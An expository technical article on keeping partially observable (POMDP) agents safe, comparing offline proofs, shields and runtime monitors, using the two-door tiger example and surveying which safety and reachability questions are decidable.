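# Runtime Shields and Offline Proofs for Agents That Cannot See the Full State

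## Hidden state and three ways to constrain an agent

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that must act without knowing the exact state of its world. The agent picks an action, the world changes partly by chance, and the agent receives an observation that usually gives only partial information about the new state. Examples include a robot steering by a noisy sensor, a doctor treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, and a dialogue system guessing what a caller wants from imperfect speech recognition. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Karl Johan Åström's work in 1965. It became common in artificial intelligence after *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected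 it to planning.

Much of the research on POMDPs is about how an agent can earn the most reward. A separate problem is how to keep the agent from doing something disastrous when it cannot always tell which actions are disastrous. Designers can prove, before the agent runs, that its way of choosing actions is safe (an offline proof), add a component that removes or replaces unsafe actions while the agent runs (a shield), or add one that reads the observations and raises an alarm when the risk gets too high (a runtime monitor). A common argument for shields and monitors is that they stay feasible where a proof does not, but how far that is true depends on the exact guarantee wanted and on how much the agent can ever find out.

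### The model and the two doors

A POMDP has finite sets of states, actions and observations, and two tables of probabilities. The first, T(s, a, s′), gives the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′. The second, O(s′, a, o), gives the probability that the agent receives observation o after action a has led to s′. An initial distribution gives the probability of each starting state. Kaelbling and colleagues also attach a reward to each state and action, which matters little for the safety questions here. Some authors attach observations to states and others to transitions, but Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, note that one can translate between the two conventions with modest overhead.

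The best-known small example comes from Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The tiger is equally likely to start behind either door. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. When it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and otherwise on the wrong side. In the original problem, opening a door resets the game, and the tiger is again placed behind a random door. For questions about safety, it is more natural to end the game when a door opens, as Fijalkow and colleagues do. The hidden state is then "tiger left" or "tiger right" until the agent opens a door, and "eaten" or "safe" afterwards.

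Two versions of this example are useful. Version A keeps the listening accuracy of 0.85, so evidence accumulates but never becomes conclusive. In version B, listening reveals the tiger's side with probability 0.5 and otherwise produces silence. The agent never hears the tiger on the wrong side, so a single sound is conclusive. Belly and colleagues built a close variant that, unlike version B, keeps the unreliable sounds and adds two rare signals, each of which can occur only when the tiger is on the side it indicates.

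### Why the agent needs memory

A policy is a rule that picks the next action, possibly at random, from the history of actions and observations. A rule that uses only the current state is often enough when the agent can see that state, but when the state is hidden, a rule that uses only the latest observation can fail badly. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) illustrates this with a small maze in which three cells look identical to the agent. The goal is south of the middle cell, and there are traps south of the two outer cells. An agent that reacts only to its latest observation must either never go south or risk going south in the wrong cell, while an agent that remembers how it got there can tell the cells apart.

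The tiger problem has the same feature. In version A, an agent that reacts only to the latest sound ends up safe at most 85% of the time. The policy that Kaelbling and colleagues computed for their original problem does better by having the agent listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. This requires only a small counter, and it is an example of a finite-state controller, a policy whose memory has finitely many settings. When they lowered the accuracy of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the required difference rose from two to five. They also point out that there is no known bound, in terms of problem size, on how large the best finite-state controller may have to be.

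A more general form of memory is the belief, the probability distribution over hidden states given the actions and observations so far. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a correctly computed belief holds everything in the history that bears on the current state, so the agent can throw the history itself away. The update follows Bayes' rule. If the old belief is b, and the agent takes action a and receives observation o, its new degree of belief in state s′ is

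b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the probability that the action led to s′, before accounting for the observation. The factor O(s′, a, o) multiplies this by the probability of observing o if action a led to s′. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to one.

In version A, suppose the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the sum is just the old belief, 0.5 for each side. "Tiger left" gets 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and "tiger right" gets 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Dividing by their total, 0.5, gives 0.85 and 0.15. A second sound from the left raises the belief in "tiger left" to about 0.970 and a third to about 0.995, but no number of sounds brings it to exactly one. A sound from the right cancels one from the left, so the only memory the agent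 needs here is a counter.

### Keeping the possibilities and dropping the probabilities

The belief support is the set of states to which the belief gives positive probability, without the probabilities themselves. To keep track of it, the agent only needs to know which transitions and observations are possible. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, write the update as a set. In the notation used above, the support B turns into

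B′ = { s′ : O(s′, a, o) > 0, and T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B }

In version B, the agent starts with the support {tiger left, tiger right}. It listens and hears nothing. Silence is possible in either state, so both stay in the support. It listens again and hears the tiger on the left. Only "tiger left" can produce that sound, so the support shrinks to {tiger left}.

In version A the support never shrinks while the agent listens, because either sound can occur with the tiger on either side. An agent that has heard the tiger ten times on the left and never on the right has the same support as an agent that has not listened. Tracking supports instead of beliefs does make the problem finite, because a model with n states has infinitely many possible beliefs but at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports. That number still grows very fast with n, and the loss of information can be serious. *Interval POMDP Shielding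 for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark on which shielding by supports had no safe support available, while filters that used probabilities still left the agent some useful safe behavior.

### What it means to be safe

An avoid specification requires the agent to enter a given set of bad states with probability zero. In the two-door example, the bad state is "eaten". The agent can meet this requirement by listening forever and never opening a door. A reach-avoid specification rules this out by also requiring the agent to reach a goal with probability one. Here the goal is "safe", the state after opening the door without the tiger.

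Version B allows this. The agent listens until it hears the tiger, then opens the other door. It never opens the wrong door, and the probability that it is still waiting after n attempts is 0.5ⁿ, or about one in a thousand after ten. The agent could conceivably hear nothing forever, but the probability of that is zero, so success has probability one and is called almost-sure. Junges and colleagues distinguish this from certain success, which would require endless silence to be impossible.

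No policy meets the same specification in version A. Whatever the agent has heard, the tiger could be behind either door, so opening one always carries some risk, but the agent must open one to reach the goal. It can make the risk arbitrarily small by waiting for a longer lead. The chance of being eaten is 3.0% with a lead of two, about 0.55% with a lead of three, and about 0.1% with a lead of four. Reaching the goal is then limit-sure, meaning the agent can achieve it with probability arbitrarily close to one, though here no policy achieves exactly one.

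Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, illustrate this with an agent that receives no useful observations and can only wait or commit. The world starts in a state where committing loses. Each time the agent waits, the world may move to a state where committing wins, but the agent cannot see whether it has. The longer the agent waits before committing, the better its odds. Policies with ever longer waits together establish limit-sure success, but the policy they approach waits forever and never wins. When the agent can see the state, limit-sure and almost-sure success coincide.

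A threshold question is whether a probability lies above or below a given number, such as whether the agent can reach the safe door with probability at least 0.99. In version A it can, by waiting for a lead of three. Checking whether a particular policy meets the threshold is much easier than determining whether any such policy exists. With two doors, simple arithmetic is enough to determine whether one exists, but no algorithm can do so for every POMDP.

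### Proof, shield and monitor

An offline proof takes a model, a specification and usually a fixed policy, and gives a guarantee about all the runs the policy could produce. For the policy that waits for a lead of two, one such guarantee is that "the agent is eaten with probability at most 3.1%". All the computation happens before the run, and nothing has to monitor the agent during it. But the guarantee covers only the analyzed policy, so if the agent keeps learning and its policy changes, the designers need a new proof.

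A shield restricts an agent's actions without fixing its policy. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of attaching one. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. When the state is hidden, the shield typically uses the history of actions and observations to update the support, then looks up which actions it may allow. In version B, it blocks both doors as long as the support contains both states. Once the support is {tiger left}, it allows the right door but still blocks the left. In version A, a shield for the avoid specification blocks both doors forever.

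A shield acts at runtime, but it depends on a computation done in advance. This computation uses a model and a specification to find which actions leave the agent with a safe way to continue, several steps ahead if necessary. (For supports, this means finding the winning region, the set of supports from which some policy can still meet the specification.) A shield therefore also involves a proof, which covers whole sets of permitted actions instead of one policy. The model can be rough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) requires knowing which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. The model must be right about which states are dangerous, however, because, as Koenighofer and colleagues point out, the shield will not keep the agent out of a state that the model wrongly treats as harmless.

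A runtime monitor does most of its computing while the agent runs, and it does not choose actions. The monitor in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) takes a model, a risk value for each state, the observations from the current run, and a threshold, and reports whether the risk exceeds the threshold. In the paper's example, an airplane is coming in to land while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. The plane gets only noisy readings of the vehicle's position, and the monitor must judge from the sequence of readings whether landing has become too dangerous. It computes the trace risk, which is the average risk of the possible states, weighted by how likely each state is given the readings. Where the model leaves the vehicle's behavior open, the monitor assumes the behavior that makes the trace risk highest.

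In the two-door example, suppose a version A agent is about to open the right door and the monitor's threshold is 1%. After two sounds from the left and none from the right, the chance that the tiger is on the right is 3.0%, so the monitor raises an alarm. After a third sound from the left, the chance falls to 0.55% and the alarm stops. These results apply only to this run, and the alarm protects the agent only if a person or another component acts on it before the door opens.

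### Where shielding came from

Shields were first developed for hardware that was too complex to verify. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small, automatically built component to a design to correct its output only when necessary and as little as possible. For example, a traffic light controller for a highway and a farm road may be too complicated to check in full, but a shield can still make sure that the two roads never have a green light at the same time. Earlier enforcement methods halted a program after a violation, inserted or suppressed actions, or held actions back until they had proved safe, and none of these suits hardware that must respond without delay. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) extended shields to agents that learn by trial and error. It computed the shield upfront from a safety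 specification and a coarse model of the environment, so that the agent would be safe even during training. That agent could see its state. Junges, Jansen and Seshia then built shields for POMDPs, where the shield has to work from the set of states that the agent might be in.

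## What can and cannot be computed in advance

With two doors, a few lines of arithmetic determine how safe the best policy is, but no general program can do the same for every POMDP. Such a program would take a model, a goal and a number such as 0.99, and report whether some policy reaches the goal with a probability above that number. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves this threshold question undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every model in finite time. Their longer journal article, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), gives the proof in detail. The result holds even for agents that receive no observations, and it rests on an older result about a simple kind of machine.

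### An agent that observes nothing

A probabilistic finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string of symbols from left to right. Each symbol has its own table of transition probabilities, so reading a symbol moves the machine to a new state partly by chance. Some states count as accepting, and every string therefore has a probability of leaving the machine in an accepting state. The emptiness problem asks whether any string at all has an acceptance probability above a given cutpoint, such as one half. As Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, writes it, the question is whether some sequence of matrices, one for each symbol read, satisfies

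πᵀ M₁ M₂ ⋯ Mₘ f > λ

Here π is the starting distribution, f is a column vector with a 1 for each accepting state and 0 elsewhere, and λ is the cutpoint. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved the problem undecidable in 1969, and Anne Condon and Richard Lipton found an independent proof twenty years later.

Turning such an automaton into a POMDP takes only a few changes. The states and the starting distribution stay the same. Each symbol becomes an action, and its matrix becomes the table T(s, a, s′) for that action. The agent receives the same observation after every step, so observations carry no information. One extra action, "stop", leads from the accepting states to a goal and from all other states to a dead end.

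An agent in this world observes nothing, so its history is just the list of actions it has taken, and a policy without randomness is a list of actions fixed in advance. If the list is a string w followed by "stop", the agent reaches the goal with the same probability that the automaton accepts w. Randomness does not help, because a randomized policy's success probability is an average over such lists, and at least one list does as well as the average. So a policy with a success probability above λ exists exactly when the automaton accepts some string with a probability above λ. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a policy exists would also solve the emptiness problem, which is impossible. Agents without observations are a special case of POMDPs, so no algorithm can answer the threshold question for all POMDPs.

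Some questions are undecidable even for small models. Rote describes a fixed automaton with 11 states and 53 symbols for which no algorithm can determine, for every starting distribution, whether some string is accepted with probability above 1/4. The difficulty arises because the strings can be arbitrarily long.

### Why a wide margin does not help

Condon and Lipton's proof shows that the problem stays undecidable even when the best policy's success probability is guaranteed to be either very high or very low. Tolerating small errors near the threshold therefore doesn't make the problem decidable, although a designer could reasonably accept such errors, for example if a program wrongly puts a probability of 0.9900001 below 0.99.

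The proof starts from machines with a finite control program and two counters. At each step, a machine can check whether a counter is zero and add or subtract one. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that these machines can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, so no algorithm can determine for every one of them whether it halts. Given one of these machines, the proof builds an automaton whose input is supposed to be a complete record of a halting run, with each counter value written as a row of identical symbols.

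Finite memory is enough to check that the record has the right format, follows the control program and ends in the halting state. The automaton must also check that each counter value follows from the one before, and for this it has to compare rows that may be longer than it can count. Rote explains how coin flips solve the problem. Suppose two rows ought to have equal lengths. The automaton flips a red coin twice for each symbol in one row, an orange coin twice for each symbol in the other, and a blue and a green coin once for each symbol in either row. If the lengths are equal, all four coins get the same number of flips, and an unbroken run of heads is as likely for red or orange as for blue or green. If the lengths differ, either red or orange gets fewer flips than blue and green do, so an unbroken run of heads becomes much more likely for that coin. With rows of 10 and 22 symbols, for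 example, the red coin gets 20 flips and the blue and green coins get 32 each. Unbroken heads on red are then about 2,000 times as likely as unbroken heads on blue or green. (The automaton detects differences that are not multiples of 12 directly, by counting modulo 12.)

Almost every comparison ends without an unbroken run and provides no evidence, so the input has to repeat the record a huge number of times. A pass through the record counts only if all its comparisons favor the same verdict. For a genuine record, the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect" are equally likely. For a false one, "incorrect" is at least 2,000 times as likely as "correct". The automaton accepts at the first "correct" verdict, unless it has already reached ten "incorrect" ones. It therefore accepts a genuine record, repeated often enough, with probability above 0.99, and an input made up only of false records with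 probability at most 0.01.

If the counter machine halts, some string succeeds with probability above 0.99, and if it never halts, no string succeeds with probability above 0.01. An algorithm that could tell these two cases apart would solve the halting problem. Other choices of the constants bring these thresholds as close to 1 and 0 as desired. For POMDPs, Fijalkow and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can tell a maximal reachability probability above 2/3 from one below 1/3. An algorithm that always answers 1/2 is never off by more than 0.5, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error for every POMDP.

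Using a small model does not avoid this difficulty either. According to *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024), a technique by Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj creates an arbitrarily wide gap while only roughly doubling the number of states. However, the plans must be extremely long. Rote estimates that the record of a run with m steps has to appear about 5 · 4^(m²) times, or more than five quadrillion times for a run of five steps.

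The result also allows partial answers. If some policy exceeds the threshold, a policy with a finite time limit does too, and a program that tries longer and longer limits will eventually find one, though the search never ends if no such policy exists. The model checkers PRISM and Storm compute both lower and upper bounds on the best probability. Fijalkow and colleagues note that these bounds are correct but are not guaranteed to meet.

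### Five objectives and three questions

Researchers in verification usually distinguish five kinds of objective. A safety objective requires the agent to stay in a set of allowed states forever. A reachability objective requires it to visit a target state at least once. A Büchi objective requires it to visit target states infinitely often, like a robot that must keep returning to its charger. A coBüchi objective requires it to eventually settle in the target states and never leave them again. A parity objective gives each state a number and requires the smallest number that recurs infinitely often to be even. Parity objectives can express the other four kinds and every requirement written in linear temporal logic, a standard specification language.

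*What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) tabulates the almost-sure and threshold questions for Büchi, coBüchi and parity objectives. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) covers safety and reachability, and *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) gives the limit-sure result for reachability. In the table below, "EXPTIME-complete" means that an algorithm can solve the problem in time exponential in the size of the model, but no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

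| Objective | Almost-sure: can a policy succeed with probability exactly one? | Limit-sure: can policies get as close to one as desired? | Threshold: can a policy succeed with at least a given probability below one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete (same answer as almost-sure) | Undecidable |
| Reachability | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable |
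| coBüchi | Undecidable; EXPTIME-complete for finite-state controllers | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Parity | Undecidable; EXPTIME-complete for finite-state controllers | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The limit-sure results for the last three rows follow from the one for reachability. If the agent can never leave the target once it arrives, reaching it once is the same as visiting it forever. The reach-avoid specification also belongs in the reachability row, because if the bad states are dead ends, a policy that reaches the goal with probability one must enter them with probability zero.

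Version A of the two-door example shows why the almost-sure and limit-sure columns differ. A longer lead can make the risk of opening the wrong door arbitrarily small, but never zero. With a lead of k, this risk is 1 / (1 + (0.85/0.15)ᵏ). A lead of eight brings it below one in a million and takes only about 11 sounds on average.

If the listening accuracy drops from 0.85 to 0.5, the sounds carry no information. The same transitions and observations remain possible, so every support is unchanged and the answer to the almost-sure question is still no. But the achievable probability of success falls from arbitrarily close to one to 0.5. Almost-sure safety, reachability and Büchi questions depend only on which events are possible, and there are only finitely many supports to examine. As Chatterjee and colleagues point out in their 2013 paper, almost-sure answers are therefore robust to errors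 in the estimated probabilities, as long as the model is right about which transitions are possible. Limit-sure reachability depends on how evidence accumulates over unlimited time, so the exact probabilities matter.

### The safest policy

The threshold question is undecidable for both safety and reachability, but safety is easier to approximate. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2020) shows that an algorithm can approximate the best achievable probability of staying safe forever, in every POMDP and to any desired precision. This is consistent with the threshold question being undecidable, because if the true value is exactly 0.99, even arbitrarily close approximations cannot determine whether it is above, below or equal to 0.99.

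The algorithm first uses a finite calculation on supports to find every set of states from which some policy can avoid the bad states with probability one. It then explores the possible histories of actions and observations, computing the exact belief after each one. It stops following a history once the belief assigns probability at least 1 − ε to one of these sets. From there, the agent can act as if the true state were in that set, ignoring a risk of at most ε.

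If a belief does not meet this condition, the algorithm's correctness depends on showing that the agent faces a real danger whatever it does. The proof removes from the belief every state with a probability below ε/n, where n is the number of states. The remaining states have a combined probability of at least 1 − ε, so they cannot form one of the sets from which the agent can stay safe. Every policy starting from them therefore has a positive probability of reaching a bad state, and Bertrand and colleagues derive a minimum for this probability that holds for all such beliefs and policies. An agent that faces this minimum risk infinitely many times survives with probability zero. As the algorithm looks further ahead, the total probability of histories that have neither failed nor met the stopping condition therefore shrinks toward zero, and the algorithm's upper and lower bounds approach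 the true value.

In one example, the agent has only one possible action and keeps receiving the same signal. It may be in a state that is safe forever or in one that can still lead to disaster. With each signal, its belief that it is in the safe state rises, from 1/2 to 4/5 to 13/14, but never reaches 1. An algorithm that waited for certainty would never finish. With ε = 1/8, an algorithm can stop after the third signal, because 13/14 is more than 1 − ε = 7/8.

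The guaranteed minimum risk can be tiny. With four states, a smallest transition probability of 0.15 and ε = 0.01, the formula in the proof gives a number below 10⁻⁸³. This is enough to prove that the computation ends, but too small to give a useful limit on how long it takes.

The same method fails for reachability because an agent can delay its decision without penalty. In the two-door example with worthless sounds, the agent can listen forever without opening a door. At any search depth, an algorithm will find a policy that has not yet failed, so the simple upper bound on the probability of success stays at one, although the true value is 0.5. When the sounds have an accuracy of 0.85, the upper bound is also one at every depth, and in that case it is correct. A person can easily tell these two cases apart, but Condon and Lipton's result means that no algorithm can do so for every POMDP.

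This difference also explains the safety row of the table. Bertrand and colleagues cite a classical result that some policy attains the highest possible safety probability. So if policies can come arbitrarily close to a probability of 1, some policy reaches it exactly, as listening forever does in version A.

### The most dangerous policy

Bertrand and colleagues' algorithm can approximate the lowest achievable risk, which is useful to a designer who chooses the agent's policy. A designer who must deploy an agent with an unknown or changing policy instead needs the highest probability with which any policy based on the agent's observations could enter a bad state. Finding this probability is a reachability problem with the bad states as the target, and no algorithm can approximate the answer for every POMDP.

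Version A shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Under the safest policy, the agent is never eaten. An agent trying to be eaten would succeed half the time by opening a door at random, and 85% of the time by listening once and opening the door where it heard the tiger. By listening longer, it could get as close to certainty as it liked. Better information therefore increases the danger from a reckless or hostile agent, even though it makes a careful one safer.

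Searching through policies can prove that an untrusted agent is dangerous, because the search will eventually find a policy with a high probability of disaster if one exists. It cannot in general prove that no such policy exists. One exception is that it is possible to prove a risk is exactly zero. Chatterjee and colleagues showed in 2009 that some policy can reach a state with positive probability exactly when a path of possible transitions leads there, since an agent that picks its actions at random will follow that path with some probability. Checking for a path is easy even in very large models. But in most realistic models some path to disaster exists, and the designer needs to know how likely an agent is to take it.

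A designer can still compute an upper bound on how dangerous a policy can be by assuming that the agent sees the full state. Such an agent can ignore the extra information and follow any policy that uses only observations, so the most dangerous policy with full information is at least as dangerous as any policy without it. Fijalkow and colleagues note that linear programming computes this maximum for a fully observed model in polynomial time. If the maximum is acceptably low, so is the danger from any agent in the modeled world, however it was trained.

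This bound is useful when harm depends mainly on bad luck or on the physical limits of the agent's actions, but much less useful when the agent would need hidden information to cause harm. For example, if a lock has a random four-digit code and allows only one attempt, an agent that cannot see the code opens it with probability 0.0001, while an agent that sees the full state opens it with probability 1. It is also unsafe to use the fully observed model to estimate the lowest risk a real agent can achieve. An agent that sees everything can avoid dangers that a real agent would miss, so the estimate may be far too low.

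### Limiting time

Restricting the problem can also make it computable. The most direct restriction is a limit on the number of steps in a run. The agent then has only finitely many possible histories, and an algorithm can work backward from the end to find the best action after each one. Fijalkow and colleagues note that, under this limit, determining whether a policy can achieve a given total reward is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which probably take exponential time. Polynomial memory is enough here because the algorithm can explore one history at a time and reuse the space.

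In version A, an agent with ten steps can listen nine times and then open the door on the side where it heard the tiger less often. This opens the safe door with probability 0.994. With nine steps, the highest probability it can reach is 0.988, so it can meet a threshold of 0.99 within ten steps but not within nine.

A time limit assumes that the run ends there or that nothing afterward matters. An agent that is safe for 1,000 steps may by then be in a position where disaster at step 1,001 is inevitable. Time limits therefore suit a single landing or medical procedure better than a system that runs indefinitely.

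Discounting replaces the hard limit with a gradual one. A reward after n steps is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is slightly below one. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between zero and one, everything after the first 149 steps adds less than 0.01 to the total, so an algorithm can approximate the best value by looking that far ahead. Madani and colleagues proved in 1999 that the exact threshold question remains undecidable, because values can again lie too close to the threshold for any given approximation to show which side they are on.

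Discounting suits safety less well than it suits money or a process that may stop at any time. With γ = 0.95, a disaster after 100 steps counts only 0.6% as much as an immediate one, so an agent can have a low discounted risk and still be almost certain to fail later.

### Worlds that sometimes reveal their state

Belly and colleagues still allow unlimited time but restrict how long the agent can remain uncertain about the state. They call a POMDP weakly revealing if, under every policy, the agent's observations identify the exact state infinitely often with probability one. A system that occasionally resets has this property if the agent can see the resets.

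The condition is needed because analyzing supports alone can give wrong answers. In the paper's counterexample, the world starts in state q₀, and the agent has only one action and always receives the same signal. The world eventually moves to another state, q₁, with probability one. The objective is to stop visiting q₁ from some point on, which is impossible. The support soon becomes {q₀, q₁} and stays that way forever, because the agent can never rule out q₀. The support does not show that the probability of q₀ shrinks toward zero. An analysis of supports must classify this set as either good or bad. If it counts the set as good because q₀ is good, it wrongly concludes that the agent succeeds. If it always counts mixed sets as bad, it misses a success in a variant of the example.

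Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger had found a similar failure with a safety objective. In their example, the agent cannot tell a state that is safe forever from one that can lead to a bad state. The agent has a positive probability of staying safe, but in the analysis of supports, the set containing both states eventually leads to the bad state with probability one.

Revelations prevent such uncertainty from building up forever, because once the support shrinks to a single state, the support and the belief contain the same information. For weakly revealing POMDPs, Belly and colleagues prove that a policy that succeeds almost surely in the analysis of supports also succeeds in the real model. A stronger version of the condition requires every state to have a positive probability of producing an observation unique to it. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*,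 Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) summarize results showing that the almost-sure, limit-sure and threshold questions all become decidable for this class, for both reachability and parity objectives.

Unlike Version A, Version B of the two-door example meets the condition, because each attempt to listen reveals the tiger's side with probability 0.5. In general, a revelation can take a long time to occur. Belly and colleagues describe a model with n + 2 states where none can occur before step 2ⁿ − 1, which is more than a billion steps for 32 states.

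They conjecture that revelations are common in practice, but leave this for others to investigate. They also suggest applying their method to any POMDP by assuming that revelations occur, which they call an optimistic reading of the model. This is risky for a safety guarantee because it excludes by assumption the cases in which the agent never finds out which state it is in.

Revelations do not help in this way when there is a time limit. Bovy and colleagues proved that maximizing reward over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard even in revealing POMDPs. They took a family of hard problems in which the agent must avoid every possible loss, and added a 50% chance of seeing the true state at each step. There is still a small probability that the agent sees nothing useful before time runs out, so to avoid every possible loss it must solve the original problem.

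### Uncertainty that comes only from the start

In Version A, the agent never learns the tiger's position for certain, but it helps that the tiger does not move while the agent listens. Fijalkow and colleagues call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Transitions can still be random, as long as anyone who knew the previous state and the action could work out the next state from the observation. All uncertainty about the current state then comes from uncertainty about the starting state. The support can never grow, and an agent that learns the state will always know it from then on.

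For this class, an algorithm can approximate the maximal reachability probability to any precision. It explores the possible histories, like the simple method that fails when sounds carry no information, but it treats loops separately. A loop is a collection of supports among which the agent can move forever, such as the single support {tiger left, tiger right} while the agent listens. If the possible states produce observations with different frequencies, an agent that stays in the loop long enough can tell them apart with any desired level of confidence. If the frequencies are the same, the agent learns nothing by staying, so the algorithm needs to consider only the ways out of the loop.

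With an accuracy of 0.85, the observation frequencies depend on which side the tiger is on, so the agent can learn where it is and the best probability of success approaches one. With an accuracy of 0.5, the frequencies are the same for both sides, so the only useful step is to open a door, and the best probability is 0.5. Looking further and further ahead could not distinguish these two cases.

The algorithm also applies when the target is a bad state. In a posterior-deterministic world, a designer can therefore approximate the highest risk that any agent acting on its observations could pose, which is impossible for POMDPs in general. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that distinguishing a value of at least v + ε from one below v takes at most triply exponential time, roughly 2^(2^(2^p)), where p is a polynomial in the size of the input. They do not show that every algorithm must be this slow,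 but a bound this large shows only that the approximation is possible in principle.

The assumption fits a patient whose disease type is unknown but fixed, or a robot that moves exactly as commanded but does not know which of several maps is correct. It fails when the state can change without the agent observing it. A robot whose wheels sometimes slip undetected becomes less certain of its position over time, and an agent facing a tiger that occasionally switches rooms silently becomes less certain of where the tiger is.

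### Several candidate worlds

Sometimes the designers have several possible models and do not know which is correct. They can represent this as a multi-environment MDP, in which the agent sees the current state but does not know which of several sets of transition probabilities applies. Version A has this form if the last sound counts as the visible state. In one environment sounds come mostly from the left, and in the other mostly from the right. If the designers can assign a probability to each environment, the model is a posterior-deterministic POMDP, because the environment never changes.

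Designers may want one policy that works in every environment on a finite list. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* reviews what is known about this worst-case problem. With two environments, the almost-sure and limit-sure questions can both be solved in polynomial time, even for parity objectives. With any number of environments, the almost-sure question is PSPACE-complete. The paper adds algorithms for the limit-sure question and for an approximate version of the threshold question. Both are undecidable for POMDPs, but they can be solved here because the only thing hidden from the agent is which environment it is in, and that never changes.

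Multi-environment POMDPs combine a list of candidate models with hidden states. An ordinary POMDP is the special case with one model, so every undecidability result above also applies to multi-environment POMDPs. Bovy and colleagues therefore study them with a time limit and ask for the highest reward that a policy can guarantee in the worst environment. This problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single POMDP.

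In some simpler models, the agent either sees the exact state or sees nothing. Maximizing reward in one known environment is then in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. To act optimally, the agent only has to remember the last state it saw, when it saw it and the current time. But if the designers are unsure how often each state becomes visible, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, even if they know exactly how the state changes.

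The problem is NP-complete, whether there is one environment or many, for agents that see nothing and for models with no randomness in their transitions or observations. Bovy and colleagues explain this by imagining an adversary who secretly picks an environment at random before the run. The agent then faces a single larger POMDP with an unknown starting state, and this POMDP belongs to the same simple class as the originals. The argument fails when sensors are unreliable, because the combined model no longer belongs to that class.

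### Limiting the agent's memory

Designers can also restrict the policy instead of the world. Almost-sure coBüchi and parity objectives are undecidable because some policies need infinite memory, which no physical device has. Chatterjee and colleagues proved in 2013 that both questions are EXPTIME-complete for finite-state controllers. These controllers need at most 2^(3dn) memory states for a model with n states and d different numbers in the parity objective, so the search is finite, though it can be large.

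Restricting policies to finite memory does not by itself help with thresholds or limit-sure reachability. A policy that follows a plan for a fixed number of steps needs only finite memory, and such policies can get as close as desired to the best reachability probability. Designers therefore have to choose a memory size in advance. Asadi and colleagues showed that limit-sure reachability becomes NP-complete for policies with small memory. Bovy and colleagues find that, with a time limit, several problems about restricted policies go from NP-complete to complete for the existential theory of the reals when the designers add a list of environments. Solving a problem in this class amounts to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The polynomials arise because the policy's action probabilities are the unknowns. If the designers also fix these probabilities,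 the model becomes an ordinary Markov chain, and they can compute its failure probability by solving a system of linear equations.

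## Proving a given policy safe before it runs

Given a finite-state controller, a computer can calculate exactly how often it fails, in time polynomial in the size of the model and the controller. The undecidability results do not apply to this problem. Many offline proofs therefore first search for a candidate policy, often slowly and without any guarantee, and then calculate how safe it is, which is much easier.

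### Combining the model and the controller

At any moment in a run, the world is in some state s and the controller has some memory setting n. Together, these determine the probability of every possible next pair. The memory setting gives the probability of each action, the model gives the probabilities of the next state and observation, and the controller then updates its memory. If α(n, a) is the probability of choosing action a, and η(n, a, o, n′) is the probability that the memory changes from n to n′ after action a and observation o, then

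P(s, n → s′, n′) = Σₐ α(n, a) T(s, a, s′) Σₒ O(s′, a, o) η(n, a, o, n′)

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of this construction for models in which each state always produces the same observation. The pairs of model state and controller memory state form a Markov chain, which moves by chance alone and has no actions to choose. The agent still cannot see the state, but this no longer makes the calculation difficult, because the chain includes every state the agent might be in.

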